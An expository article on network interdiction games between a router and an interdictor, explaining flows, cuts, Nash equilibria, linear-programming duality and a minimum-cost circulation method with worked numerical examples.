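# Network interdiction games on capacitated flow networks: how a router and an interdictor reach equilibrium

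## What is the conflict, and what must a reader know to follow it?

A network interdiction game is a mathematical model of a conflict over a transport network. One player, the router, sends goods from a source to a destination along links of limited capacity and pays for each route used. The other player, the interdictor, removes links to stop the goods and pays for each removal. The subject belongs to game theory and to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and logistics.

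Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018), in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, describe two situations that fit the model. In one, a company pumps oil, water or gas through pipelines while attackers pick pipes to tap or break. In the other, smugglers carry illegal goods over roads and rivers while a security agency sends out inspectors to catch them. The router can therefore be the honest party or the criminal, and the mathematics is the same. The names "router" and "interdictor" are clearer than "defender", which can mean either side depending on the situation. Dahan and Amin (2016), in *Security Games in Network Flow Problems*, use "defender" for the router, whereas Matuschke (2022), in *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems*, uses it for the side that inspects.

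Both players choose at the same time. The router sends the goods without knowing which links are gone and cannot redirect them on the way, so goods due to cross a removed link never arrive. Roughly, the router wants to deliver a lot at a low transport cost, and the interdictor wants to cause a large loss at a low removal cost.

### Flows, paths and cuts

The network is a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links (edges). Each edge has a capacity, the most it can carry. In a small example, goods travel from a source s to a hub m, either directly (s→m) or through a town a (s→a, a→m). They then go on to a destination t, either directly (m→t) or through a town b (m→b, b→t). The edge s→m has capacity 2, and the other five edges each have capacity 1.

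If each edge carries one tonne, the list of these six amounts is an edge flow. The flow is feasible because no edge carries more than its capacity and, at every node except s and t, as much leaves as arrives. At the hub, for example, two tonnes arrive and two leave. Altogether, two tonnes travel from s to t.

The edge flow doesn't specify which route each tonne takes. The two tonnes might follow s–m–t and s–a–m–b–t, or they might follow s–a–m–t and s–m–b–t. Each of these is a path flow, a list of the amounts sent along each complete path, and both put exactly one tonne on every edge. A router with no enemy would have little reason to prefer one, since both cost the same to transport. But if an interdictor removes s→a and b→t, the first path flow loses one tonne, because a single path used both edges, while the second loses both tonnes, because each path used one of those edges. Dahan and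 colleagues therefore define the router's choice as a path flow.

The flow on an edge is the sum of the flows on all the paths that contain it. The flow decomposition theorem guarantees that edge flows can also be split back into path flows. In a network without cycles, you do this by following edges that still carry flow from s until you reach t. You assign this path the smallest amount on any of its edges, subtract that amount from every edge on the path, and repeat until no flow is left. Every round empties at least one edge, so a network with six edges never needs more than six paths. The theorem is useful because a network can have far more paths than edges. A chain of twenty stages, each with a direct road and a detour through one town, has 60 edges and more than a million paths, so it is much easier to calculate with edges and split the answer into paths at the end.

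A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from s to t. In the example, s→m and s→a form a cut of capacity 3, and m→t and m→b form a cut of capacity 2. All goods must cross every cut, so no flow can exceed 2. The flow above reaches 2, so it is a maximum flow. Because a flow of 2 exists, no cut can have a capacity below 2, so the second cut is a minimum cut.

The largest flow equals the smallest capacity of a cut in every such network, not just in this example. This is the max-flow min-cut theorem, which Ford and Fulkerson proved in the 1950s after T. E. Harris brought them a problem about railway traffic. If the numbers on the edges instead represent the resources needed to remove each edge, the minimum cut is the way to stop all traffic with the fewest resources.

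### Why a predictable player loses

An interdictor who knows the minimum cut has not yet solved the problem. If the router expects the whole cut to vanish, the router sends nothing, and the interdictor has paid for an empty road. A smaller game shows what happens next. Suppose a smuggler can carry 3 tonnes by a north road or 1 tonne by a south road, and a single inspector can watch one of them and seize whatever comes along it. These are the tonnes that arrive:

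| | Inspector watches north | Inspector watches south |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler goes north | 0 | 3 |
| Smuggler goes south | 1 | 0 |

A pure strategy is a single choice, such as "go north". A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the opponent is doing. If the smuggler always goes north, the inspector's best response is to watch north, and nothing gets through. But the smuggler's best response to an inspector who always watches north is to go south. In each of the four boxes, one player would have preferred to choose differently.

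A mixed strategy gives each pure strategy a probability. If the inspector watches north three times in four, the smuggler delivers an average of 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 of a tonne by going north and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 of a tonne by going south, so switching roads gains nothing. If the smuggler goes north one time in four, an average of 3/4 of a tonne arrives wherever the inspector stands. Each strategy is then a best response to the other, which is what defines a Nash equilibrium. The smuggler takes the more lucrative road less often because the inspector guards it more.

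On a full network, Dahan and colleagues interpret mixing as the router choosing routes at random and the interdictor dispatching inspectors or attackers at random. The interdictor may remove several edges at once, so an interdiction plan is a probability distribution over sets of edges. The six-edge network has 64 such sets, including the empty set.

The router can also avoid being exploited without randomising, because goods can be divided. Sending one tonne every time has the same average result against any interdiction plan as sending four tonnes one time in four and nothing otherwise, provided the paths and proportions are the same. The later paper relies on this equivalence. Dahan and Amin wrote that both players must randomise in any equilibrium when transport and attack are both worthwhile, which is too strong for the router. An interdictor cannot split an attack in this way, since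 in this model an edge is either intact or removed.

In this game, an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side has a reason to leave. John Nash defined the concept in 1950 and proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, if mixing is allowed. His proof does not give a method for finding one, and the definition does not explain how real smugglers and inspectors might reach one. Players who keep adjusting to each other may not reach an equilibrium either. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no rule of adjustment meeting a few basic requirements can lead to Nash equilibrium in every game.

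The two-road game is zero-sum: whatever one player gains, the other loses. Such a game has a value, here 3/4 of a tonne. The smuggler can guarantee delivering at least that much on average, and the inspector can keep the average from going higher. Zero-sum games are also much easier to solve than two-player games in general. As Dahan and Amin recall, von Neumann reduced them to linear programming, explained below, while computing an equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, which is strong evidence that no fast general method exists.

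A game is not zero-sum when one player pays a cost that the other does not receive. Dahan and Amin point to a model of ticket inspection on a subway, due to Avenhaus and Canty, which is equivalent to Dahan and Amin's game on a network with a single edge. The passenger decides whether to pay, and the transit authority decides whether to inspect. Suppose the fare is 2, the fine for riding without a ticket is 10, and an inspection costs the authority 1, none of which goes to the passenger. In equilibrium, the authority inspects with probability 1/5, which makes the passenger indifferent between paying and dodging, since 10 × 1/5 = 2. The passenger dodges with probability 1/10, which makes the authority indifferent between inspecting and not, since 10 × 1/10 = 1. If the cost of an inspection doubled, the passenger would dodge twice as often, while the authority would inspect as often as before.

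With several routes, the same reasoning applies to each one. In an example from Matuschke, a smuggler earns a fixed amount minus the cost of the route, and pays a penalty if an inspector is anywhere on it. If the smuggler earns 10 and the penalty is 16, a route that costs 2 stops being worthwhile once the chance of inspection passes (10 − 2)/16, or one half. For a route that costs 6, one quarter is enough. The inspecting side can therefore guard routes less heavily when they cost the smuggler more, and it looks for the cheapest random plan that gives every route a high enough chance of inspection.

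### Linear programs and their prices

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear limits. Suppose an oil company has two routes that share one pipe. A unit of oil earns 3 on the first route and 2 on the second. The shared pipe can carry 4 units, and each route also has a pipe of its own that can carry 3. Writing x and y for the amounts on the two routes, the company wants to

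maximise 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, y ≤ 3, and x, y ≥ 0.

The best plan is x = 3 and y = 1, which earns 11. Doubling the limit on the shared pipe and adding the limit on the first route's own pipe gives 2(x + y) + x ≤ 8 + 3, or 3x + 2y ≤ 11, so no plan can earn more.

The multipliers in that argument (2 for the shared pipe, 1 for the first route's pipe, 0 for the second's) act as prices. Imagine a buyer who wants to take over all the company's capacity, at a price u per unit for the shared pipe and v and w for the other two. The company will sell only if the capacity that a unit of oil uses fetches at least what the oil would have earned, so the buyer needs u + v ≥ 3 and u + w ≥ 2, with no negative prices. The buyer wants to

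minimise 4u + 3v + 3w.

The cheapest acceptable offer is u = 2, v = 1, w = 0, which totals 11. The company's problem is called the primal, and the buyer's is called the dual. Strong duality is the theorem that if either problem has an optimal solution, so does the other, and the two optimal values are equal.

Each pipe's price is the amount the company could gain from one more unit of capacity there. An extra unit in the shared pipe would raise its earnings by 2, to 13, and an extra unit in the first route's own pipe would raise them by 1, to 12. Enlarging the second route's pipe would add nothing, because only one of its three units is in use.

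This last observation is half of a general rule known as complementary slackness. At an optimum, a limit with a positive price must be binding, meaning that the company fills the pipe completely. The other half is that the prices along any route carrying oil must add up to exactly what a unit earns, as they do here, with 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 0 = 2. If a third route through the shared pipe earned only 1 a unit, the company would leave it empty, because each unit would use up capacity worth 2. The converse statements can fail, since a full pipe can still have a price of zero. They do hold for a careful choice among the optimal solutions, a property called strict complementary slackness.

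A minimum cut is an optimal solution of the dual of the maximum flow problem, with every price equal to 0 or 1. In the six-edge network, the minimum cut corresponds to a price of 1 on m→t and m→b and 0 on the other edges. At these prices, every path from s to t costs at least 1 per tonne, and the network's whole capacity costs 2, the same as the maximum flow. The max-flow min-cut theorem is therefore a case of strong duality.

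Linear programming duality also shows that the two-road game has a value. The smuggler solves a linear program to maximize the guaranteed delivery, with one constraint for each road the inspector might watch. In the dual program, the inspector finds the lowest ceiling on deliveries. The optimal dual values of the constraints, 3/4 and 1/4, are the probabilities with which the inspector watches each road.

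## How is the game defined, and why does it have an equilibrium?

The full game takes place on a directed network without cycles, so goods that leave a node can never return to it. There is one source s, one destination t and one kind of good. Dahan and colleagues give each edge three positive numbers: a capacity c, a transport cost b for every tonne the router sends over it, and a removal cost d. Each tonne that arrives is worth p1 to the router, and each tonne that the interdictor stops is worth p2 to the interdictor, where p1 and p2 are both positive.

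The router chooses a path flow that respects the capacities. The interdictor chooses a set of edges to remove, possibly the empty set. A path that contains no removed edge delivers everything the router sent along it, and any other path delivers nothing. The effective flow is the total that arrives, and the interdicted flow is the rest. The payoffs are

u1 = p1 × effective flow − transport cost of all flow sent,

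u2 = p2 × interdicted flow − total cost of the removed edges.

If the players randomise, they do so independently, and each wants to maximise their own average payoff. The values p1 and p2 can differ. For example, an oil company may lose far more from a stolen barrel than the thief makes by selling it.

### What the assumptions mean

Dahan and Amin say the rule against rerouting is justified because both players choose at the same time. The rule would fit badly if a dispatcher could watch the network and redirect trucks already on the road.

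The router pays in advance to transport everything it sends. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018) interpret this payment as an access fee to the network's owner in the first version of their paper, *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Security Games*. If the router paid only for goods that arrived, sending a tonne on a risky path could never lose money as long as p1 exceeded the path's cost, so the interdictor could not deter the router from sending it. With payment in advance, a tonne on a path that costs 2 is worth sending at p1 = 10 only if it has at least a 20% chance of arriving.

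Only cost limits how many edges the interdictor can remove, so it could remove the whole network. In some earlier models, such as one by Washburn and Wood, the inspector can check only a single edge. The cost of removing several edges is the sum of their individual costs, with no discount for neighbouring edges. The gains don't add up in the same way, because a tonne whose path contains two removed edges is lost only once.

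In their earlier work, Dahan and Amin set the removal cost of each edge equal to its capacity. The later model allows any positive cost, so a low-capacity edge can cost more to remove than a high-capacity one. It still excludes partial removals, which would let some of the flow through.

A model with a single source and a single destination can also represent networks with several of each. In *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions*, Dahan and Amin (2015) add an artificial source, connect it to the real ones with free edges of unlimited capacity, and do the same for destinations. In their model, the unlimited capacity also makes these edges too expensive to remove. In the later model, one would have to set the removal cost high separately.

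### An example

An example network has four nodes between s and t. Transport costs 1 per tonne on every edge, p1 is 10 and p2 is 1.

| Edge | Capacity c | Removal cost d |
|---|---|---|
| s→1 | 6 | 3 |
| 1→t | 4 | 1 |
| 1→2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2→t | 6 | 6 |
| s→3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3→t | 5 | 5 |
| s→4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4→t | 5 | 5 |

There are four paths. Three of them (s–1–t, s–3–t and s–4–t) cost 2 per tonne, and the detour s–1–2–t costs 3.

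Without an interdictor, the router would fill the network by sending 4 tonnes on s–1–t, 2 on s–1–2–t, 5 on s–3–t and 1 on s–4–t. Transporting these 12 tonnes would cost 4 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 26, so the router would earn 120 − 26 = 94.

Suppose the interdictor removes 1→t and s→3, at a cost of 1 + 2 = 3. The 4 tonnes on s–1–t and the 5 on s–3–t are lost, and 3 tonnes arrive. So u1 = 10 × 3 − 26 = 4, and u2 = 1 × 9 − 3 = 6. The interdictor can't do better than 6 against this flow. Removing s→1 and s→3 instead also earns 6, since it stops 11 tonnes at a cost of 5. Removing both s→1 and 1→t is wasteful because the same 4 tonnes cross both.

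The router, however, would do better to send 6 tonnes by the detour and 1 tonne on s–4–t, which avoids both removed edges and earns 70 − 20 = 50. The interdictor would respond by removing s→1 instead, which stops 6 tonnes at a cost of 3. The router would then move to s–3–t, and so on.

As with the smuggler's two roads, the interdictor must randomize in any equilibrium on this network. If the interdictor always removes the same edges, the router avoids them, and the interdictor would rather remove nothing and save the cost. But if the interdictor removes nothing, the router sends all 12 tonnes, and removing 1→t and s→3 becomes worthwhile again.

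### An equivalent zero-sum game

The example isn't a zero-sum game. When the router sends 12 tonnes, the two payoffs add up to 94 if the interdictor removes nothing and to 10 if the interdictor removes 1→t and s→3. Some changes also benefit both players. If the router sends nothing and the interdictor removes those two edges, they earn 0 and −3, but if the router sends 12 tonnes and the interdictor removes nothing, they earn 94 and 0. Dahan and Amin noted in 2015 that their version of the game also isn't strictly competitive, a weaker condition than zero-sum that requires any change that helps one player to hurt the other.

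As in the ticket game, the trouble comes from the costs. Dahan and colleagues remove it by changing the payoffs in a way that leaves the players' incentives alone. Write S for the total flow sent, A for the effective flow, T for the transport cost and R for the removal cost, so that u1 = p1A − T and u2 = p2(S − A) − R. The new payoffs are

v1 = u1/p1 + R/p2 = A − T/p1 + R/p2,

v2 = u2/p2 − S + T/p1 = −A + T/p1 − R/p2.

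These payoffs always add up to zero. Dividing by p1 or p2 only converts money into tonnes. The router also receives a bonus, R/p2, but it depends only on what the interdictor does, so it doesn't change which flow is best against a given interdiction plan. Similarly, the interdictor's adjustment, −S + T/p1, depends only on what the router sends, so it doesn't change which removals are best against a given flow. The old and new games therefore have the same best responses, and since an equilibrium is a pair of best responses, they have the same equilibria.

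The table shows the change for two flows in the example. "Full" is the 12-tonne flow, and "detour" is the 7-tonne flow that avoids 1→t and s→3.

| Router sends | Interdictor removes | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | nothing | 94 | 0 | 9.4 | −9.4 |
| full | 1→t and s→3 | 4 | 6 | 3.4 | −3.4 |
| detour | nothing | 50 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| detour | 1→t and s→3 | 50 | −3 | 8 | −8 |

If the interdictor removes the two edges, the router gains 46 in the old game by switching from the full flow to the detour. In the new game it gains 4.6, which is 46 divided by p1. If the router sends the full flow, the interdictor gains 6 in both games by removing the edges, because p2 is 1.

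The payoffs don't carry over. In a zero-sum game, v1 is the same in every equilibrium, but u1 can vary. For example, suppose a network has a single edge, where c, b and d are all 1, with p1 = 10 and p2 = 1 as before. If the router sends 1 tonne, the interdictor gains 1 from removing the edge and pays a cost of 1, so it is indifferent. Sending 1 tonne is optimal for the router as long as the interdictor removes the edge with probability at most 0.9. Each such probability gives an equilibrium, and the router's payoff u1 falls from 9 to 0 as the probability rises from 0 to 0.9, while v1 stays at 0.9.

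### Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable

Some games have several equilibria, and if each player follows a different one, the result may not be an equilibrium. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. The interdiction game doesn't have this problem because it is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

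To see why, suppose that flow f and plan P form one equilibrium, and flow f′ and plan P′ form another. Write v(f, P) for the average value of v1, which the router wants to raise and the interdictor wants to lower. Since f is a best response to P, switching to f′ can't raise v, so v(f, P) ≥ v(f′, P). Since P′ is a best response to f′, switching to P can't lower v, so v(f′, P) ≥ v(f′, P′). Together,

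v(f, P) ≥ v(f′, P) ≥ v(f′, P′).

The same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives v(f′, P′) ≥ v(f, P′) ≥ v(f, P), so all four values are equal. Since f is a best response to P and f′ does equally well against P, f′ is also a best response to P. Similarly, since P′ is a best response to f′ and P does equally well against f′, P is also a best response to f′. So f′ and P form an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so do f and P′.

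A smuggler and a security agency can therefore each compute an equilibrium strategy without agreeing on which equilibrium to play. Dahan and Amin pointed out in 2015 that the set of equilibria is also convex, so an interdictor who has found two equilibrium plans can toss a coin each day to choose between them and still be following an equilibrium plan.

### Why an equilibrium exists

None of this proves that the game has an equilibrium. Nash's theorem covers games with finitely many pure strategies, but the router has infinitely many, since 2, 2.1 and 2.11 tonnes on the same path are all different flows.

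To get around this, we can replace a random flow with its average, which gives both players the same expected payoffs against any interdiction plan, as the previous section noted. The payoffs match because, for a fixed set of removed edges, each path contributes to both players' payoffs in proportion to its flow. The average is also feasible, because if a random flow never exceeds an edge's capacity, its average doesn't either.

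Dahan and Amin (2015) consider a simple case in which each edge's removal cost equals its capacity and a maximum flow can travel entirely along paths with the lowest transport cost, α per tonne. If p1 is below α, the router sends nothing. If p1 is above α but p2 is below 1, the interdictor removes nothing, because removing even a full edge would cost more than it gained. If p1 exceeds α and p2 exceeds 1, there is an equilibrium in which the interdictor removes a minimum cut with probability 1 − α/p1 and otherwise removes nothing, and the router sends a maximum flow with probability 1/p2 and otherwise sends nothing. Averaging the router's strategy gives one in which it always sends the fraction 1/p2 of the maximum flow.

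In the general game, the router can therefore look for a single flow that gives the best guaranteed value of v1. Let z stand for the guarantee. The problem is to

maximise z, subject to

z ≤ A − T/p1 + R/p2 for every set of edges the interdictor might remove,

flow on each edge ≤ its capacity,

with no negative amounts on any path. There is no need to list the random plans as well, because the average of v1 under a random plan can't be lower than its value for the worst set in that plan.

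This is a linear program. In the example, let w, x, y and q be the tonnes on s–1–t, s–1–2–t, s–3–t and s–4–t. The constraint for removing nothing is

z ≤ 0.8w + 0.7x + 0.8y + 0.8q,

and the constraint for removing only 1→t is

z ≤ −0.2w + 0.7x + 0.8y + 0.8q + 1.

The second one is stricter whenever w is above 1, which is exactly when removing 1→t more than repays the interdictor's cost.

The program has an optimal solution because sending nothing guarantees z = 0 and the capacities bound z from above. By strong duality, its dual has one as well. The dual has a nonnegative variable for each set of edges the interdictor might remove. Because z has coefficient 1 in the objective and in each of the corresponding constraints, these variables must sum to 1, so they are the probabilities of an interdiction plan. The dual variables for the capacities measure how much the router could still gain against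 that plan. Minimising the dual objective gives the interdictor the lowest possible upper bound on v1.

By strong duality, the highest average v1 that the router can guarantee equals the lowest cap that the interdictor can place on it. If both players use their optimal strategies, v1 averages this value. The router can't raise the average by switching strategies because the interdictor's strategy caps it, and the interdictor can't lower it because the router's strategy guarantees it. The two strategies are therefore best responses to each other, which makes them an equilibrium.

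However, using the program to compute an equilibrium is practical only for small networks. With |Λ| paths and |E| edges, Dahan and colleagues count |Λ| + 1 variables and 2^|E| + |E| constraints. In their first version, they counted infinitely many variables, one for each possible flow, although they also noted that the router need not randomise. The example has only 5 variables and 264 constraints, which any solver can handle. But the chain of twenty stages from the previous section, with its 60 edges, would have over a million variables and more than 10^18 constraints. Reading those constraints at a billion per second would take about 36 years. Dahan and colleagues therefore work with a much smaller problem, which limits the flow on each edge instead of listing every set of edges.

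## How does a minimum-cost circulation problem give the equilibrium?

The smaller problem uses a calculation that the interdictor can make for each edge separately. Removing an edge that carries f tonnes earns at most p2 × f and costs d, so the removal repays its cost when f equals d/p2, the edge's break-even flow. In the example, s→3 costs 2 to remove and p2 is 1, so its break-even flow is 2 tonnes. The interdictor gains 3 by removing this edge if the router sends 5 tonnes over it, but loses 1 if the router sends only 1 tonne.

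Dahan and colleagues consider a router that never lets an edge carry more than its break-even flow. With S for the total flow sent and T for its transport cost, as before, the router's problem is to

maximise S − T/p1, subject to

flow on each edge ≤ min(c, d/p2),

with no negative amounts on any path. The objective is the payoff the router would get if the interdictor removed nothing, divided by p1. Write λ for a path and b_λ for the cost of sending one tonne along it. Each tonne on λ then adds 1 − b_λ/p1 to the objective, which is 0.8 for a path that costs 2 and 0.7 for the detour.

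### Why limits on single edges are enough

In the example, the linear program in the previous section needed a constraint for each of the 256 sets of edges. The minimum-cost circulation problem has only a limit for each of the eight edges, yet its solution protects the router against all 256 sets.

An interdictor who removes several edges stops at most the sum of the flows on them, and less if some goods would have crossed more than one. If each of these flows is at most d/p2, the stopped goods are worth no more than the removals cost. So if no single edge is worth removing, no set of edges is either.

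The same reasoning gives the router a guarantee in the zero-sum version of the game, where it receives v1 = A − T/p1 + R/p2. The effective flow A is S minus the interdicted flow, so

v1 = (S − T/p1) + (R/p2 − interdicted flow).

If the router stays within the limits, the second bracket is never negative, so v1 is at least S − T/p1 whatever the interdictor removes.

### The circulation

Adding one edge turns this into a minimum-cost circulation problem, a standard problem in operations research. The edge runs from t back to s, has no capacity limit and costs −1 per tonne. Every other edge costs b/p1 per tonne and has the limit min(c, d/p2). Goods travel in closed loops, so the amount entering each node, including s and t, equals the amount leaving it. The negative cost is the reward for delivering a tonne, measured in units of p1. For example, a tonne that goes round s→1→t→s costs 0.1 + 0.1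 − 1 = −0.8. The total cost of a circulation is T/p1 − S, so minimising it is the same as maximising S − T/p1.

These are the limits in the example, together with the optimal flow:

| Edge | Capacity c | Break-even flow d/p2 | Limit | Optimal flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1→t | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1→2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 2→t | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| s→3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3→t | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
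| s→4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4→t | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

One way to find this flow is to start with an empty network, find a loop with a negative cost, send as much flow around it as the limits allow, and repeat. The loops through s–1–t, s–3–t and s–4–t each cost −0.8 per tonne and have room for 1, 2 and 1 tonnes respectively. The loop through the detour costs −0.7 per tonne and has room for 2 tonnes, because s→1 already carries 1 of the 3 tonnes its limit allows. After that, every edge out of s is at its limit. The algorithm never has to undo a choice in this example, but in a harder network an early choice can be a mistake, so the algorithm must also be able to take flow off an edge by sending it backwards at the opposite cost.

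The total cost is −0.8 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = −4.6, so the router's problem has the value 4.6.

The circulation problem has one unknown for each edge instead of one for each path, so the chain of twenty stages needs 61 unknowns, counting the return edge, instead of more than a million. The solution is an edge flow, which the router still has to split into path flows. Any split works, because S and T depend only on the amounts on the edges. In the example, the only possible split sends 1 tonne along s–1–t, 2 along s–1–2–t, 2 along s–3–t and 1 along s–4–t.

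The router could send far more than these 6 tonnes, but it might then guarantee itself less. For example, a third tonne on s–3–t would add 0.8 to S − T/p1, but the interdictor could then stop 3 tonnes at a cost of 2 by removing s→3, which would bring v1 down to 4.4. We need the dual to show that the router can't guarantee more than 4.6 in any other way.

### The dual and its two prices

As in the oil company's problem, we can put a price on each limit. Every edge here has two limits, so it gets two prices, neither of them negative: ρ per tonne of its break-even flow and μ per tonne of its capacity. Suppose the prices along every path add up to at least what a tonne on that path adds to the objective:

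Σ (ρ + μ) over the edges of λ ≥ 1 − b_λ/p1, for every path λ.

Now take any flow within the limits. Its objective value S − T/p1 is at most the sum of the prices that its tonnes meet on their way. Counting edge by edge, this sum is (ρ + μ) × flow, added over all edges. Since no edge carries more than d/p2 or more than c,

S − T/p1 ≤ Σ (ρ × d/p2 + μ × c) over all edges.

The dual problem is to choose prices that minimize the right-hand side. By strong duality, this minimum equals the maximum of S − T/p1.

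In the example, the optimal prices are ρ = 0.7 on s→1, ρ = 0.1 on 1→t, ρ = 0.8 on s→3 and μ = 0.8 on s→4. All other prices are zero. The prices add up to 0.8 on s–1–t, 0.7 on the detour and 0.8 on each of the other two paths, exactly as required. Their total cost is 0.7 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.6.

The quantity 1 − b_λ/p1 is also a probability. Since the router pays for transport in advance, it is the chance of interdiction at which path λ stops being profitable. For a path that costs 2, this is 80%. The chance that the interdictor removes at least one edge of a path is at most the sum of the chances for its individual edges. So if ρ is the chance of removing an edge, the values of ρ along a path that costs 2 must add up to at least 0.8 to take away all the profit.

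The capacity price μ measures the profit that the interdictor leaves to the router. Removing s→4 costs 5, but the edge can carry only 1 tonne, so the interdictor would lose 4 by removing it even if the router filled it. The interdictor therefore does not remove it, and each tonne of capacity there is worth p1 × μ = 8 to the router. Each unit of ρ adds the break-even flow d/p2 to the dual objective, and each unit of μ adds the capacity c. The solution that minimizes the objective therefore uses ρ on edges whose break-even flow is below their capacity and μ on edges whose break-even flow is above it.

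If the two are equal, the dual doesn't determine the split. They are equal in the single-edge network of the previous section, where any ρ from 0 to 0.9 is optimal, with μ = 0.9 − ρ. This is why the router's payoff varied from one equilibrium to another.

No optimal ρ can reach 1. Each unit of ρ adds to the cost, so an edge with a positive ρ must lie on some path λ where the prices add up to exactly 1 − b_λ/p1. This sum is below 1 because transport always has a positive cost.

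### Potentials instead of paths

As written, the dual has a constraint for every path. To avoid listing the paths, we can give each node i a number y_i, called its potential, with y = 0 at s and y = 1 at t. For every edge i→j, the potentials must satisfy

y_j − y_i ≤ b/p1 + ρ + μ.

If we add these inequalities along a path, the potentials in the middle cancel and the left-hand sides sum to 1. The right-hand sides sum to b_λ/p1 plus the prices on the path, so those prices must sum to at least 1 − b_λ/p1, as before.

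Conversely, any prices that satisfy the path constraints have suitable potentials. If each edge has length b/p1 + ρ + μ, we can set each node's potential to its shortest distance from s or 1, whichever is smaller. The potential then rises along each edge by at most that edge's length, and it equals 1 at t because every path from s to t has length at least 1.

In the example, node 1 has potential 0.8 and nodes 2, 3 and 4 have potential 0.9. The potential rises by 0.8 on s→1, with 0.1 for transport and 0.7 for the risk of removal. Along the detour from node 1, it rises to 1 in two steps of 0.1, which cover only transport. On the direct edge 1→t, it rises by 0.2, with 0.1 for transport and 0.1 for ρ. Without this ρ, the direct path would be more profitable than the detour.

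With potentials, the chain of twenty stages needs 60 constraints of this kind, one per edge. Dahan and colleagues give this version in their appendix, but the objective there mistakenly pairs c with ρ and d/p2 with μ. With those coefficients, the interdictor in the example would attack only s→4, where every removal loses money. The main text has the correct pairing, as does Matuschke, who restates both programs with p1 and p2 equal to 1.

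The calculation is simpler if every path has the same transport cost α, with α below p1. The router then maximises (1 − α/p1) × S, so it needs a maximum flow within the limits min(c, d/p2). In the dual, each edge of a minimum cut for these limits gets a price of 1 − α/p1. When every removal cost equals the capacity and p2 exceeds 1, this is the equilibrium Dahan and Amin found in 2015.

### The conditions for an equilibrium

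Take an optimal flow and an optimal set of prices. For each path, define the required path probability as

π_λ = 1 − b_λ/p1 − Σ μ over the edges of λ.

If the interdictor blocks λ with exactly this probability, the router earns p1 times the sum of the capacity prices on λ for each tonne it sends along λ. In the example, π is 0.8 for s–1–t and s–3–t, 0.7 for the detour and 0 for s–4–t.

Dahan and colleagues prove that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if and only if some optimal flow and some optimal prices satisfy these conditions:

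- **Flow condition:** on average, the router sends the optimal amount along each path.
- **Edge condition:** the interdictor removes each edge with probability ρ.
- **Path condition:** the interdictor removes at least one edge of each path λ with probability at least π_λ.

They also prove that an interdiction plan with these edge and path probabilities always exists. The "if" half of the theorem needs little beyond complementary slackness, while the "only if" half takes more work. Complementary slackness gives three rules. An edge with a positive ρ carries exactly d/p2, and an edge with a positive μ carries exactly c. On any path that carries goods, the prices add up to 1 − b_λ/p1, so the values of ρ alone add up to π_λ.

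Suppose the interdictor follows a plan that meets the edge and path conditions. Each tonne the router sends along path λ earns p1(1 − h) − b_λ on average, where h is the chance that the interdictor blocks the path. Since h is at least π_λ, the tonne earns at most p1 times the sum of μ along the path. Adding these bounds over all tonnes and grouping them by edge shows that a flow earns at most p1 × Σ μ × flow. The flow on each edge can't exceed its capacity c, so this total is at most p1 × Σ μ × c.

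The optimal flow reaches this ceiling. On a path that carries goods, h is at most the sum of ρ along the path, which is π_λ. Since h is also at least π_λ, it equals π_λ, and each tonne earns the full p1 times the sum of μ. Every edge with a positive μ is also full, so the total equals the ceiling. No other flow can earn more, so the optimal flow is a best response.

This argument also shows that the interdictor never removes two edges at once from a path that the router uses. The chance of blocking such a path equals the sum of the chances of removing each of its edges, which is possible only if no two of those edges are ever removed together.

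The interdictor can't earn more than zero against the optimal flow because, as shown above, every edge carries at most d/p2. The sets in its plan earn exactly zero. They contain only edges with a positive ρ, and each of these carries exactly d/p2, just enough to offset the cost of removing it. No goods would have crossed two edges in the same set, so no lost flow is counted twice. The plan is therefore a best response, and the two strategies form an equilibrium.

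### What each side earns

The proof also gives payoffs of p1 × Σ μc for the router and 0 for the interdictor. The other averages follow from the same two solutions. Every sum in this table runs over all edges.

| Average quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flow sent | S | 6 |
| Interdicted flow | Σ ρ × d/p2 | 3.8 |
| Effective flow | S − Σ ρ × d/p2 | 2.2 |
| Transport cost | T | 14 |
| Removal cost | Σ ρd | 3.8 |
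| Router's payoff | p1 × Σ μc | 8 |
| Interdictor's payoff | 0 | 0 |

The router's payoff matches the original definition, since 10 × 2.2 − 14 = 8. The interdictor pays 3.8 to stop 3.8 tonnes. In the zero-sum version, v1 is 8/10 + 3.8 = 4.6, which is the optimal value of both the router's problem and its dual. All equilibria share this v1, so the router can't guarantee more than 4.6 by exceeding a break-even limit.

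All of the router's profit comes from the single tonne on s–4–t, which always arrives and earns 10 − 2 = 8. The other five tonnes cost 12 to transport, and on average only 1.2 of them arrive, which brings in 12. The router would earn just as much by not sending them, but that wouldn't be an equilibrium. The interdictor would then gain nothing by removing s→1 or s→3, so it would stop, and the router would want to send goods there again.

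So a little extra protection on a vulnerable pipe may be worth nothing to a pipeline company. Suppose the company raises the cost of removing s→3 from 2 to 3. The break-even flow rises to 3 tonnes, and the company sends one more tonne. On average, 0.2 tonnes of it arrive, which just covers its transport cost, so the company still earns 8. A second tonne of capacity on s→4 would raise the company's payoff to 16, because that edge would still not be worth attacking.

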